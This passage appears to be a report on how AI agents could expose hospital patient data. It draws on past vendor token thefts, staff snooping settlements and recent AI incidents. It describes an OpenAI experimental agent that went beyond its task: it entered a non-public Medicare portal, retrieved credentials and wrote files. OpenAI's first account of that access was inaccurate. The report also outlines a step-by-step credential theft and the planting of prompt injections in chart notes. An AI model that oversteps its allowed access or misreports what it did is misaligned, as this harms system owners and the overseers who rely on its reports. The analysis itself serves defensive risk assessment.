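Some tokens may also have still worked after the contracts they were issued for had ended. OneDigital (2026) called Salesloft its "former" provider in a letter about the theft. But the letter came months after the theft, and OneDigital may have dropped Salesloft because of it.

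### How the same theft would reach hospital records

Suppose a vendor runs an agent that prepares summaries overnight for the next day's appointments at 300 hospitals. A theft like the one at Drift would go as follows.

1. The vendor holds a standing credential for each hospital, because no clinician is logged in at night. This may be a refresh token or a cryptographic key that its software uses to obtain new access tokens.
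2. An intruder gets into the vendor by an ordinary route, such as a phishing email, a portal without a second login check or a programmer's account.
3. The intruder finds where the vendor stores the credentials and copies them.
4. Using each credential in turn, the intruder asks the hospitals' interfaces for charts. Each interface accepts the token and returns the data.
5. Each hospital's system attributes the requests to the vendor, whose agent reads hundreds of charts every night anyway.
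6. The requests continue until somebody notices and revokes the credentials.

Requests made with a vendor's stolen tokens may still differ from the vendor's own. Genuine requests from Drift came only from a published list of internet addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat requests from any other address as suspect. The intruder used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses could have blocked those requests. Hospitals could apply the same rule to an agent's vendor, though it would not stop an intruder who sent requests from the vendor's own servers.

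Every step in the prediction has a precedent at some vendor, so the uncertain part is the starting point, which is how agents will get access to hospitals' systems. Some vendors will hold standing credentials for hundreds of hospitals, but others may install the agent inside each hospital's own systems, where an intruder would have to steal the credentials one hospital at a time. An agent built by the EHR's maker may not need an outside token. Intruders would then target the EHR maker, and one of these companies, Oracle Health, has already had a breach that affected nearly 20 million people.

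### What agent vendors share with earlier vendors

Like TriZetto, an agent vendor can accumulate old data without meaning to. The vendor has good reasons to save the text the model works from, including fetched chart data. For example, it may need to trace errors or settle a dispute about what the agent did. After a year, the saved text could amount to a partial copy of thousands of charts. It would include data from silent access, which the hospital might not know the vendor had.

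Agent vendors also rely on subcontractors and can add new ones after a hospital has approved the product, so the hospital's review of those suppliers can be outdated within months. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new outside companies that would process data for Drift and its other services. One of the three was another chatbot company.

Shared infrastructure lets one theft affect many customers. Drift's customers had separate Salesforce systems, each with its own users and settings, but Salesloft kept their tokens in a single cloud environment. An agent vendor that stores its hospitals' credentials together would create the same weakness, however carefully each hospital had set up its own account.

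### What agents add

The most obvious difference is that an agent has live access to records. Someone who steals a vendor's file gets what the vendor held that day, but someone who steals an agent's credential can also read the records of patients who arrive the next week. The credential can also open parts of the chart that many vendors never receive. When Witty testified, UnitedHealth had seen no evidence that the criminals took doctors' charts or full medical histories, whereas an agent that summarizes charts has to be able to read them. The difference is partly one of degree, since Xsolis and others had live connections to EHRs before anyone called their products agents.

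A second difference is that some agents can write to patients' charts. Oracle Health's agent for nurses enters bedside observations, and an intruder with such an agent's credentials could enter false ones. The intruder could also plant a prompt injection in a note for another agent to read. None of the companies in these cases has reported that an intruder changed a patient's chart, so these breaches can't be used to estimate how often this would happen or how soon a hospital would notice.

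The third is the outside model provider. Many agent vendors send the text of the chart to another company that runs the language model. Under HIPAA, that company is a subcontractor with its own duties to protect the data. It may serve many agent vendors at once, so if it keeps the text, it could hold data from more hospitals than any one vendor does.

However, an intruder at the model provider would usually get less than one at the agent vendor. A program on the vendor's side attaches the token, so the model provider sees the data that comes back but has no credential for fetching more. This protection disappears if the vendor hands over the token so that the provider can call the hospital's interface itself. Some providers offer this arrangement because it is simpler to build.

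### When a token exposes less than a copy

Agents could also make vendor breaches smaller. Many vendors now hold bulk copies of patient data, and intruders took such copies from Change Healthcare and Xsolis. An agent can instead fetch the data a task needs and keep none of it afterward. If its access token covers one patient and expires in minutes, a thief who steals the token gets very little. The hospital can also revoke the token, whereas the criminals kept a copy of the Change Healthcare data even after UnitedHealth paid the ransom.

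The Drift theft provides some evidence for this, because the same intruder took tokens from one vendor that gave different amounts of access. The Salesforce tokens allowed bulk exports. The tokens for Drift's email connection opened only the accounts that customers had set up to work with Drift. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder used them to read email from "a very small number" of accounts and could not have reached any others at the same organizations. At the software company Elastic, the theft exposed a single mailbox, though a few of its messages contained passwords or keys that might still have worked.

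A short token lifetime gives much less protection on its own. For programs that run with no user present, the SMART on FHIR specification recommends access tokens that last five minutes. If a thief could fetch ten charts a second, an invented but plausible rate, five minutes would be enough for 3,000 charts, six times the threshold for a breach to appear on the federal portal. The thief may also have longer than five minutes. According to The Hacker News, the intruder at Salesloft also took refresh tokens, which get around the limit. Stealing the vendor's cryptographic key would have the same effect.

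The advantage of keeping no copies also depends on how soon someone notices the intruder. If TriZetto had deleted each insurance report after use, the intruder could not have read old reports but could still have read new ones as they passed through over 10 or 11 months. An agent vendor that stores nothing would likewise expose little data in a two-day intrusion like the one at Xsolis, but a great deal in one that lasted a year.

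So the argument requires that the agent work only while a clinician is logged in, that its token be limited to the patient on the screen, and that the vendor delete what the agent reads. If the vendor keeps transcripts, a thief can steal those without needing a token. If it also holds standing credentials, the hospital faces the old risk of stolen credentials as well as the new risk of stolen transcripts.

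It fails for most overnight work, given how hospitals are likely to set that work up. An agent that prepares the next day's clinic might need 200 charts, but a "system" permission commonly covers every patient at the hospital. The hospital could remove most of this excess access by keeping the long-lived credential itself and issuing the agent a token each night that covers only the patients on the schedule. That takes extra work, and many EHRs may not make it easy to limit a program to a list of patients that changes every day.

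## Staff snooping, leftover accounts and access that is too broad

Many hospital employees can open nearly as many charts as a vendor's service account can, so a worker can usually read a neighbor's chart without a stolen password or technical skill. An AI agent that uses the worker's login starts with the same access.

### Why staff can open so many charts

A patient with chest pain might deal with a triage nurse, an emergency doctor, a radiographer, a pharmacist, an on-call cardiologist and several shifts of ward nurses within two days. To limit staff to the records of their own patients, the hospital would need a constantly updated list of who was caring for whom. Ward assignments and appointment schedules provide some of that information, but they don't include a specialist who gives a quick opinion in the corridor.

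Hospitals also tend to grant too much access because the harm from granting too little is more obvious. Too little access can delay treatment, and doctors will complain immediately. Access that is too broad puts patients' privacy at risk, often without anyone noticing.

Emergency override, which staff often call "breaking the glass", is a compromise between open and closed charts. It typically works like this:

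1. A clinician looks up a patient whose chart her account does not normally open.
2. The EHR displays a warning that access to this chart is restricted and that the audit log will record what she does.
3. She picks a reason from a list or types one. Some systems also ask for her password again.
4. The chart opens at once.
5. The EHR marks the entry in the audit log so that someone can check it later.

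Nobody approves an override in advance, so the protection depends on clinicians knowing that somebody may ask about it afterward. HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency but lets them design it. Many US hospitals keep most charts open to clinical staff and require an override only for sensitive ones, such as those of celebrities, psychiatric patients and the hospital's own employees.

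When normal access is narrow, overriding it can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analyzed logs from hospitals in central Norway whose record system relied heavily on an override of this kind. In one month, staff used it on about 54 percent of the roughly 99,000 patients whose records they opened, and about 43 percent of some 12,000 users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the override was used far too often to count as an exception. They also thought that checking the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and the recorded reasons were mostly uninformative.

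The study is old and covers one region, and a US hospital that restricts only a few sensitive charts would presumably see far fewer overrides. It still shows that strict limits can leave staff with broad access if the limits are easy to override.

Agents could make the override click for restricted charts nearly useless. Having to give a reason at least interrupts a person, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for every chart in about a second. The sensible design is to leave the override out of the agent's tools, so that a clinician has to decide whether to open the restricted chart.

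### Four cases of misused logins

OCR has settled several cases in which someone misused a login that worked as intended. The table compares four of them. The hospitals did not admit liability, so OCR's findings describe potential violations.

| | Yakima Valley Memorial | Memorial Healthcare System | Montefiore | BayCare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose login** | 23 security guards | Former employee of an affiliated doctor's office | One employee | Former non-clinical worker at a doctor's practice |
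| **Period of improper access** | 2016 and 2017 | April 2011 to April 2012 | January to June 2013 | One alleged date, October 8, 2018 |
| **People affected** | 419 | 80,000 through this login | 12,517 | One known |
| **How it came to light** | Not public; the hospital reported it to OCR | Internal investigation | Police tip in May 2015 | Patient's complaint |
| **OCR on log review** | No failure cited | No regular review | No regular review | No regular review |
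| **Payment** | $240,000 | $5.5 million | $4.75 million | $800,000 |

The guards at Yakima, a community hospital in Washington State, worked in the emergency department. They used their own logins to open records containing names, addresses, insurance details and some treatment notes, according to HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023). Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* notes that the guards did not need electronic patient data for their jobs. So the usual defense of broad access, that a clinician might need the chart in a hurry, did not apply to them. The dates in the table come from the hospital's later owner, as cited by Commins (2023).

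The case was too small for the public breach portal, and outsiders know the details only because OCR investigated and settled.

In the Yakima agreement, HHS cited only the requirement to have reasonable security policies and procedures, but the hospital also had to write new rules limiting access to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights. HIPAA's security rule uses much the same words, so a hospital's duty to control access already covers an AI agent's account.

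At Memorial, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, someone used the former office employee's login every day for a year. Memorial had no working procedure for reviewing and ending users' access, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). It also did not regularly review its logs, although it had identified that risk several times in its own risk analyses between 2007 and 2012.

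In April 2012, Memorial first reported improper access by two of its own employees. Its internal investigation then found improper access by 12 users at affiliated doctors' offices, according to Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017). Some of the access led to federal charges over selling patient data and filing fraudulent tax returns. A Memorial spokesperson disputed many of OCR's allegations and stressed that the hospital system had come forward itself, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement* (2017).

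The Montefiore employee took names, addresses, Social Security numbers and insurance details from the New York hospital's EHR and sold some of them to an identity theft ring. In the settlement agreement, HHS dates the access from January 1 to June 30, 2013, or about 69 patients a day. The hospital learned of the theft almost two years after it ended, when police said they had evidence that someone had stolen one patient's information. OCR found that the hospital had potentially failed to record and examine activity in its systems and to review its logs regularly. Without these safeguards, the hospital could not detect the theft until years later, according to HHS's *The OCR Settlement with Montefiore Medical Center* (2024).

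The most recent of the four settlements involves BayCare, a Florida health system. A former patient complained that a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her chart. OCR traced the access to a login issued through a doctor's practice that shared patients with BayCare (HHS, 2025). OCR described the login's owner as a former employee of the practice, but did not say whether that person had already left by October 2018 or name the person who used the login. The case may involve leftover access, a current worker with too much access, or a borrowed password.

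OCR objected to how much access the login gave. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with BayCare cites a failure to authorize access in line with the minimum necessary standard. BayCare had given the practice access so that both could care for the same patients, but that did not justify unlimited access for a non-clinical worker. An agent that handles scheduling or billing for a clinic would be in much the same position as that worker.

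In three of the four cases, OCR alleged that nobody regularly reviewed the logs. At Montefiore and BayCare, the first warning came from outside the hospital. The cases are better evidence of how long misuse can last when nobody checks than of how often log review would catch the culprit, because OCR tends to settle cases where it has found failures. A hospital that spots a snooping clerk within a week and dismisses her is unlikely to pay millions in a settlement.

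### Snooping in 2026

Staff still look at records out of curiosity, even in hospitals that warn them not to. By November, UK health organizations had told the data protection regulator about more than 300 cases of unauthorized access, according to ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). The regulator wrote to over 200 health service leaders, asking each for a personal assurance that safeguards were working.

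SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that, in one of the year's British cases, about 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened the records of one seriously injured child without proper justification. Another employer dismissed 11 workers and warned 14 over records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks. These British figures cannot be used to estimate a US rate because the reporting rules differ, but OCR describes similar behavior in small breaches.

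In a West Virginia lawsuit, a family alleges that a medical administrator secretly read their records for years and used the information in a family dispute (Dickerson, 2026, *Family says woman violated HIPAA, ‘weaponized’ info*). No court had ruled on the claim when it was reported in July. If the claim is true, very few patients were affected but the harm to them was considerable, and a count of affected people would not reflect that harm.

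### How many breaches begin inside the organization

*Evaluation of Causes of Protected Health Information Breaches* (Jiang and Bai, 2019) classified 1,138 large breaches reported to OCR between October 2009 and December 2017. It found that 53 percent began inside the organization. Theft by outsiders or unknown people accounted for about a third, and hacking for 12 percent.

That 53 percent includes letters sent to the wrong address, emails sent to the wrong recipient and staff who took data home, so most of it is not snooping, though people sometimes cite it that way. The figure also predates the surge in hacking, so the same analysis of this year's portal data would almost certainly show a much smaller internal share.

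Insiders look even less important when breaches are measured by the number of records exposed. *Healthcare Data Breaches* (Seh, Zarour and colleagues, 2020) attributed 0.5 percent of the health records exposed from 2005 to 2019 to deliberate insiders, based on a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Accidental disclosures made up 26 percent of the incidents but under 6 percent of the records.

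This is consistent with the small breaches reported to OCR, which are numerous but expose few people each. It suggests that counting exposed records would be a poor way to find problems with agents inside the EHR.

### Excess reading

The cases suggest three ways agents could fail while using valid access. The most likely is that an agent with a broad role reads more than its task needs.

The harm at Yakima required both access that the guards' jobs did not call for and a wish to look. An agent with too much access can open records it doesn't need without any such wish. Suppose a nurse asks for a patient's latest potassium result. If the agent's tool returns two years of laboratory results, the agent has read hundreds of values to report one. If it is unclear where something is recorded, the agent may open the clinic notes and scanned letters as well, because doing so takes almost no extra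 effort. A search for a common surname may return five patients, and the agent may open all five charts to find the right one.

Reading extra pages of the right patient's chart is wasteful and increases what a thief could find in a saved transcript, but it may not break any rule at a hospital that lets treating clinicians see the whole chart. Opening the four charts of the wrong patients is much closer to what the Yakima guards did. Breach records cover this second kind of access, but they support predictions about agents only indirectly. They show that hospitals grant access that jobs don't need and that few barriers prevent its use. Experiments are needed to measure how often an agent reads records it doesn't need, and researchers have begun to run them.

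The prediction could fail in a hospital whose tools return only the data an agent requests and whose agents handle one patient at a time. It would also fail if models read little more than a task required. Developers have some reason to build such models, because every page a model reads adds expense and delay, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

### Snooping through an agent

The second prediction concerns people. A worker could use an agent to snoop, and perhaps get what she wants without ever opening the chart.

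To find out why her neighbor was in the hospital last week, a curious clerk would have to search for his name in the EHR, open his chart and read through the notes. With an agent, she can ask for the reason for his last admission and get a two-sentence answer. This tells her just as much about him and is no more permissible under HIPAA than opening the chart herself.

The account the agent used determines what the hospital can later find out. If the agent acted under the clerk's login, her name should appear next to the neighbor's chart, as if she had opened it herself. If it used a service account, the log may show only that the agent read the chart. The hospital would then need a separate record that connects the request to the clerk.

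An agent also allows snooping that would be tedious by hand. The clerk might not know a patient's name but could ask the agent which teenagers came in after Saturday's car crash. To find out by hand, she would have to open dozens of charts, each leaving an entry under her own name in the access log. The agent would do the searching and might give her only the few that matched.

More seriously, an agent might answer questions from people who cannot open charts at all. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own greater authority on behalf of someone who has less. Suppose Yakima had removed the guards' access to records and later given all staff an assistant for finding out which bed a patient was in. If the assistant ran on a service account that could read whole charts, a guard could ask it what was wrong with the patient in bed 12 and regain the access the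 hospital had removed. To prevent this, the software around the model has to check what the person asking is allowed to see before fetching anything. Telling the model to be discreet is a much weaker safeguard, because the guard can keep rephrasing the question.

Agents could plausibly make snooping harder. Access logs record when a chart was opened and for which patient, but seldom why, so a worker can claim to have clicked on the wrong name. A worker who asks an agent about a neighbor makes the request in her own words. If the hospital keeps those requests and links them to the worker, it could have better evidence than access logs provide. But the stored requests would be another collection of sensitive text, and somebody would have to read them.

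None of the four settlements involved an AI tool, so the prediction that staff will use agents to snoop is an extrapolation. But the motive to snoop is well documented. About 40 people opened one injured child's records, and it would be surprising if workers like them never used an agent to look for the same kind of information.

### Leftover access

The third prediction is that agents' accounts will stay active after they are no longer needed. OCR has repeatedly dealt with this problem among human users. Besides Memorial, HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of its settlements and penalties, includes a 2018 case against a Colorado hospital and a 2020 case against a city health department, both of which failed to end a former employee's access.

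When a hospital employee resigns, payroll has to know, and a well-run hospital uses that notice to close the person's accounts. The former worker at Memorial had been employed by a separate doctor's office, so Memorial's payroll department would not necessarily have learned of the departure. Closing the account depended on someone at the office telling Memorial, or on Memorial checking its list of users.

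An agent is even further removed from payroll. It has no resignation date, and it can fall out of use gradually. A department may lose interest after a six-month trial, or the doctor who arranged the trial may move to another hospital. The vendor may also rename the product and set up a second account without closing the first. In each case the credential may keep working because nobody is responsible for revoking it. Imprivata's survey suggests that many hospitals already lack an established way to manage agents' identities.

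An agent that runs on a schedule can keep using leftover access by itself. If a clinic stops reading its overnight summaries and nobody cancels the job, the agent will keep fetching the next day's charts every night. The summaries may pile up on a server that nobody checks, even without an intruder or any bad intent. A person's leftover access, by contrast, is harmless until somebody uses it, as is an agent's credential that sits in a vendor's files, where a thief might find it.

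A hospital can give an agent's account an end date when it creates the account. Access then stops unless someone renews it, even if everyone has forgotten the account exists. Hospitals could have done the same for staff at affiliated offices, but Memorial evidently did not. An end date can also stop a useful agent from working because someone missed an email, which gives busy administrators a reason to set the date far in the future.

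### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

The most obvious difference between staff and a language model is motive. A model has no neighbor or former spouse to look up and no buyer for Social Security numbers. It can still act for a person with such motives or follow a planted instruction, but on its own it would not pick out the injured child because the case was in the news. If curiosity and greed cause most improper access by staff, an agent working alone should commit fewer violations of that kind per chart it can open.

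An agent could open far more charts, however. The Montefiore employee took six months to open the charts of 12,517 patients. At ten charts a second, the invented rate used earlier for a thief, software could open the same number in about 21 minutes. Volume matters for ordinary errors too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital's agents carry out 5,000 tasks a day and open one wrong patient's chart in every 1,000 tasks. That error rate might seem tolerable, but it would mean five wrong charts a day and about 1,800 a year.

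Hospitals also rely on deterrence, which works on people. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tested it in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information*, a controlled trial at a large academic medical center. Monitoring software identified 444 employees who had opened records without authorization, and about half received an email warning. Roughly 2 percent of the warned employees opened records without authorization again, compared with 40 percent of the others.

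That is a huge effect for an email. The result comes from a single institution, and Culbertson led a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The trial also counted only the repeat offenses that the software detected, so a warned employee who kept snooping but avoided detection would have looked like a success. Even so, these problems could account for much of the gap between 2 and 40 percent and still leave a substantial effect.

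The email presumably worked because employees realized that someone was watching and that they could lose their jobs. An agent can't lose a job, and it won't carry a warning into its next task unless someone adds the warning to its instructions. The nearest equivalent is a standing instruction to open only the charts a task requires, but the trial provides no evidence about whether models follow one. However, a hospital can narrow the permissions of every agent of the same type at once, whereas an email to one nurse doesn't change what other nurses do.

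The trial's result should carry over fairly well to staff who snoop through an agent, because they can still read a warning email and worry about being dismissed. But the hospital can send that email only if it knows who made the request. If the log records only a service account, the clerk who asked about her neighbor will never get the warning, and she may reasonably conclude that nobody is checking.

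### Confining software to one patient

A defender of agents could reply that this argument treats them too much like nurses. Nobody can predict which patients a nurse will need to see during a shift, and no hospital could run a ward by giving each nurse a new login for every patient and every question. An agent's task is usually known when it starts, so the hospital can give it a short-lived token for only the patient on the doctor's screen. The agent then cannot open another patient's record, however badly the model behaves.

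The reply is correct about what is technically possible, and it answers most of the worry about wrong charts when the work involves a single patient. It is less useful for work that spans many patients. A doctor who asks which of her diabetic patients have missed a blood test needs an agent that can search all of their charts. An agent that helps the doctor covering the hospital at night may need any chart on any ward, just as the doctor does. A token for one patient also doesn't stop an agent from reading more of that patient's chart than it needs, unless the token limits data types too. Free-text notes are hard to divide by type, since a single note can mention a potassium level, a divorce and a history of addiction.

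Agents will be easier to confine than nurses, but hospitals may still not use narrow tokens. Narrow permissions take longer to set up and lead to complaints when they block something useful, while a broad role copied from an existing job works on the first day. Hospitals have also left some of the worst excesses in staff access in place even though they were easy to fix. Yakima could have removed the guards' access to charts without inconveniencing a single doctor, and Memorial's own analyses had identified unreviewed logs as a risk for years.

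## Reported cases in which AI tools exposed health data

In September 2024, an AI note-taker used a former physician's leftover access to record a meeting about patients at an Ontario hospital. In later cases, US staff put patient data into outside AI tools, and an OpenAI agent reached a non-public part of an Australian government health site.

### A note-taker at an Ontario hospital

On September 23, 2024, doctors at the hospital met online for hepatology rounds, a meeting about patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI tool that records and transcribes meetings, joined the call. It recorded a discussion of seven inpatients and emailed a transcript and summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital, according to Captain Compliance's *The AI Scribe Breach That Exposed Patients*.

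The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The hospital had not approved the tool. In a letter to the hospital, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner identified two "critical security gaps". The physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* explains that the meeting's organizer had also never removed him from the calendar invitation. The commissioner relied at least partly on what the hospital had reported.

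The hospital deactivated the physician's work email account, but this did not stop the invitations because they were going to his personal address, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. They were still arriving 15 months later, when he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar. The tool joined the rounds that month.

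The calendar invitation was in effect a credential with no expiry date, and it gave its holder access to a meeting where doctors discussed patients. Even hospitals that keep careful lists of accounts are unlikely to include calendar invitations.

If the physician had used the invitation to listen in himself, that would have been a breach too, but the tool also made a written copy and sent it to 65 people. Many of them were presumably entitled to attend the rounds, so the improper disclosure was mainly to the former staff and to Otter.ai's maker.

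The email probably also led to the tool's discovery, since all its recipients could see that something had recorded the meeting. A note-taker that sent its summary only to its owner might have kept recording the rounds for months.

The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on December 17, 2024 (McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*), 85 days after the meeting. The commissioner's response became public on October 27, 2025 (DWW's *An Otter disaster*). The commissioner's office has issued guidance on AI scribes, the tools that draft clinical notes from recorded conversations (IAPP's *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance*). In the US, a breach affecting only seven patients would not have appeared on the public breach portal.

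Whether Otter.ai counts as an agent is debatable. Scassa calls it agentic because it can find meetings, join them and share the results without the user's direct involvement. However, it seems to have followed a fixed routine of joining whatever was on the calendar, without choosing its own steps toward a goal. The case is good evidence about what happens when software inherits access that people have forgotten, but weaker evidence about language models' judgment.

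### Patient data in unapproved AI tools

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an AI tool that the institution had not approved. The worker presumably had permission to use the data on the job, but had no authority to give it to an outside company.

Loma Linda University Health (2026), a California health system, described a similar case in a notice posted on July 27. On May 25, during a research study approved by an ethics board, someone accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The file may have included medical record numbers, birth dates and limited clinical information about orthopedic care. The health system investigated and asked for the data to be deleted from the platform.

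The research team probably did not need all of those details for whatever it wanted the AI to do. HIPAA generally stops treating a file as PHI once the sender has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier, including medical record numbers and full birth dates. Removing these identifiers before the upload might have prevented the breach, even with an unapproved tool.

In both cases, the AI tool received only what a person gave it. The failure would have been much the same if the worker had sent the file to a personal email account or an online storage service. Both cases resemble the ordinary staff disclosures that make up much of OCR's small-breach totals, though the Johns Hopkins case was large enough for the public breach portal.

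AI tools give staff a new reason to make this mistake. A clinician gains nothing by mailing a chart to a stranger, but a chatbot can turn a long discharge note into a short letter in seconds, and the clinician has to give it the note first. The size of the breach depends on what the worker uploads, and a spreadsheet can expose thousands of patients as easily as a pasted note exposes one.

An upload is also harder to reverse than a misdirected letter, which the recipient can send back unopened. A hospital can ask an AI company to delete a file, but it usually has to rely on the company's assurance that no copies remain. The company's response affects the hospital's risk assessment under HIPAA.

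The hospital may have little record of such an event. The EHR's audit log might show that a worker opened or exported the data, which could be part of the job. The upload itself would appear in the AI company's records, or in the hospital's network logs if the hospital monitors that kind of traffic.

Alder reports that the security company Netskope, which monitors such uploads, found that protected health information was the most common type of sensitive data that health care workers uploaded to personal cloud storage, generative AI tools and other unapproved places. Netskope profits from concern about these uploads, and its finding doesn't show how likely any one worker is to make one. But Wolters Kluwer's survey suggests that many health workers use unauthorized AI tools. If even a small share of them enter patients' details, the cases that reach the news are a tiny fraction of the total.

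### OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was supposed to use published statistics.

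While looking for the figure, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on June 19 it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia runs the site, which offers public statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got into a non-public part of the site and searched technical files and source code for the figure.

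Services Australia had not opened that part of the site to the public, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The agent exceeded its task by taking steps that neither the people who set the task nor the system's owner had permitted. No human intruder was involved, and the agent had no plan to steal anything.

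OpenAI has given two accounts of what the agent reached, first in an email to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes, and then in the public statement.

| | Email, September 10 | Statement, September 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal files** | Read parts of program files and settings | Retrieved internal files |
| **Credentials** | No evidence of access | Retrieved |
| **Files written** | A small test file | Wrote files |
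| **Patient records** | No evidence of access | Not accessed |

The accounts conflict on credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between them, but its first assurance appears to have been wrong. This point matters because a credential can give access to other systems.

The two accounts agree on patient records, and the Australian government's early assessment was similar. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). His government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent probably got into a health agency's system without reaching any patient's data. That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's review of its own agent, and the government was still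 reviewing the breach in October.

Some experts doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported evidence from archived copies of the site that it may have been misconfigured, leaving the agent no barrier to get around. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller statement, admitting that the agent had retrieved credentials and written files. Even if the site was misconfigured, these actions went well beyond reading published statistics and make an innocent explanation harder to accept.

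Reports that the agent concealed its actions remain unconfirmed. The agent's activity logs would be the best evidence, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote. OpenAI has admitted that it was slow to tell Australia, but that concerns the company's conduct rather than the agent's.

### How the Australian breach came to light

OpenAI, not Services Australia, first reported the intrusion. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began checking earlier training and evaluation runs to see whether its models had affected other organizations. By August 12, 54 days after the intrusion, its security team had documented the Medicare access.

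OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. He now thought it better to give notice with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. He agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach "might not have been discovered", although he described it as "not super-sophisticated".

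The developer held the useful record of what the agent did, so the organization the agent entered depended on the developer to check that record and report what it found. A hospital that uses a vendor's agent could be in the same position if the vendor keeps the transcripts. Searching the records can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, which no hospital could afford.

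US health privacy law would probably not have required OpenAI to give notice in a similar case. Aggregate statistics and source code are not PHI, so accessing them is not a breach under HIPAA. OpenAI was also doing its own research rather than handling patient data for a hospital, so it would not have been a business associate. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it.

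### How far the older patterns fit

The Ontario case closely matches the prediction about leftover access. As with the former office worker's login at Memorial, someone the hospital didn't employ kept access because no one removed it. The case also shows that a tool given access to a calendar or mailbox gains every forgotten permission stored there. The physician had probably stopped noticing the invitations, but Otter.ai acted on one within weeks.

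The uploads at Johns Hopkins and Loma Linda fit the pattern of staff sending data to the wrong place. These uploads and Serviceaide's open database provide very little evidence about AI agents.

The Australian case has no close match in the breach records, which mostly describe people who wanted data for themselves or who made mistakes. The agent's only task was to answer a question about skin medicines. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps an employee who borrows a colleague's password to finish a job on time, which hospitals may not consider an attack.

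This weakens the argument that a model lacks a snooper's motives, because an unfinished task may be enough to make an agent look for access it was never given. Suppose a hospital's agent has to find out which diabetic patients have missed a blood test, and the EHR rejects one of its queries. The agent should report the refusal, but if it behaved like OpenAI's, it might look for another way to get the data, such as a password somebody had left in a shared document.

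Restricting an agent to a token with limited access therefore works only if the agent cannot find one with broader access. OpenAI's statement also covers the Victorian Department of Health, where agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried but failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. OpenAI found no access to individual medical records at either organization. What the agents obtained depended at least partly on how well each organization had secured its systems.

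A hospital's agent would probably be less likely to do this. OpenAI's model was experimental, had fewer safeguards than a product and could use the open internet. An agent that summarizes charts may have only a few tools, each of which runs one kind of query, so it has few ways to go beyond its task. An agent that can browse the web or write and run its own programs is more like OpenAI's model. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its response included network restrictions, more monitoring and controls to block live internet access.

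OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. According to Information Age, Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organizations' websites, although the company told the inquiry that it had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

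A few publicized cases cannot show how often AI tools expose health data. Nobody has counted the meetings that AI note-takers joined without exposing such data, or the patient files that staff pasted into chatbots undetected.

OpenAI's figures come closest to a rate, but a rate calculated from them would mean little. Its review covered "billions" of runs, so 100 affected organizations would be fewer than one per ten million runs. But the review was still going on, one organization could have been affected many times, and many runs may never have given the model a reason or an opportunity to exceed its task. The rate could be far higher for a hospital agent that has a query refused every day, or close to zero if the agent's tools give it no way around the refusal.

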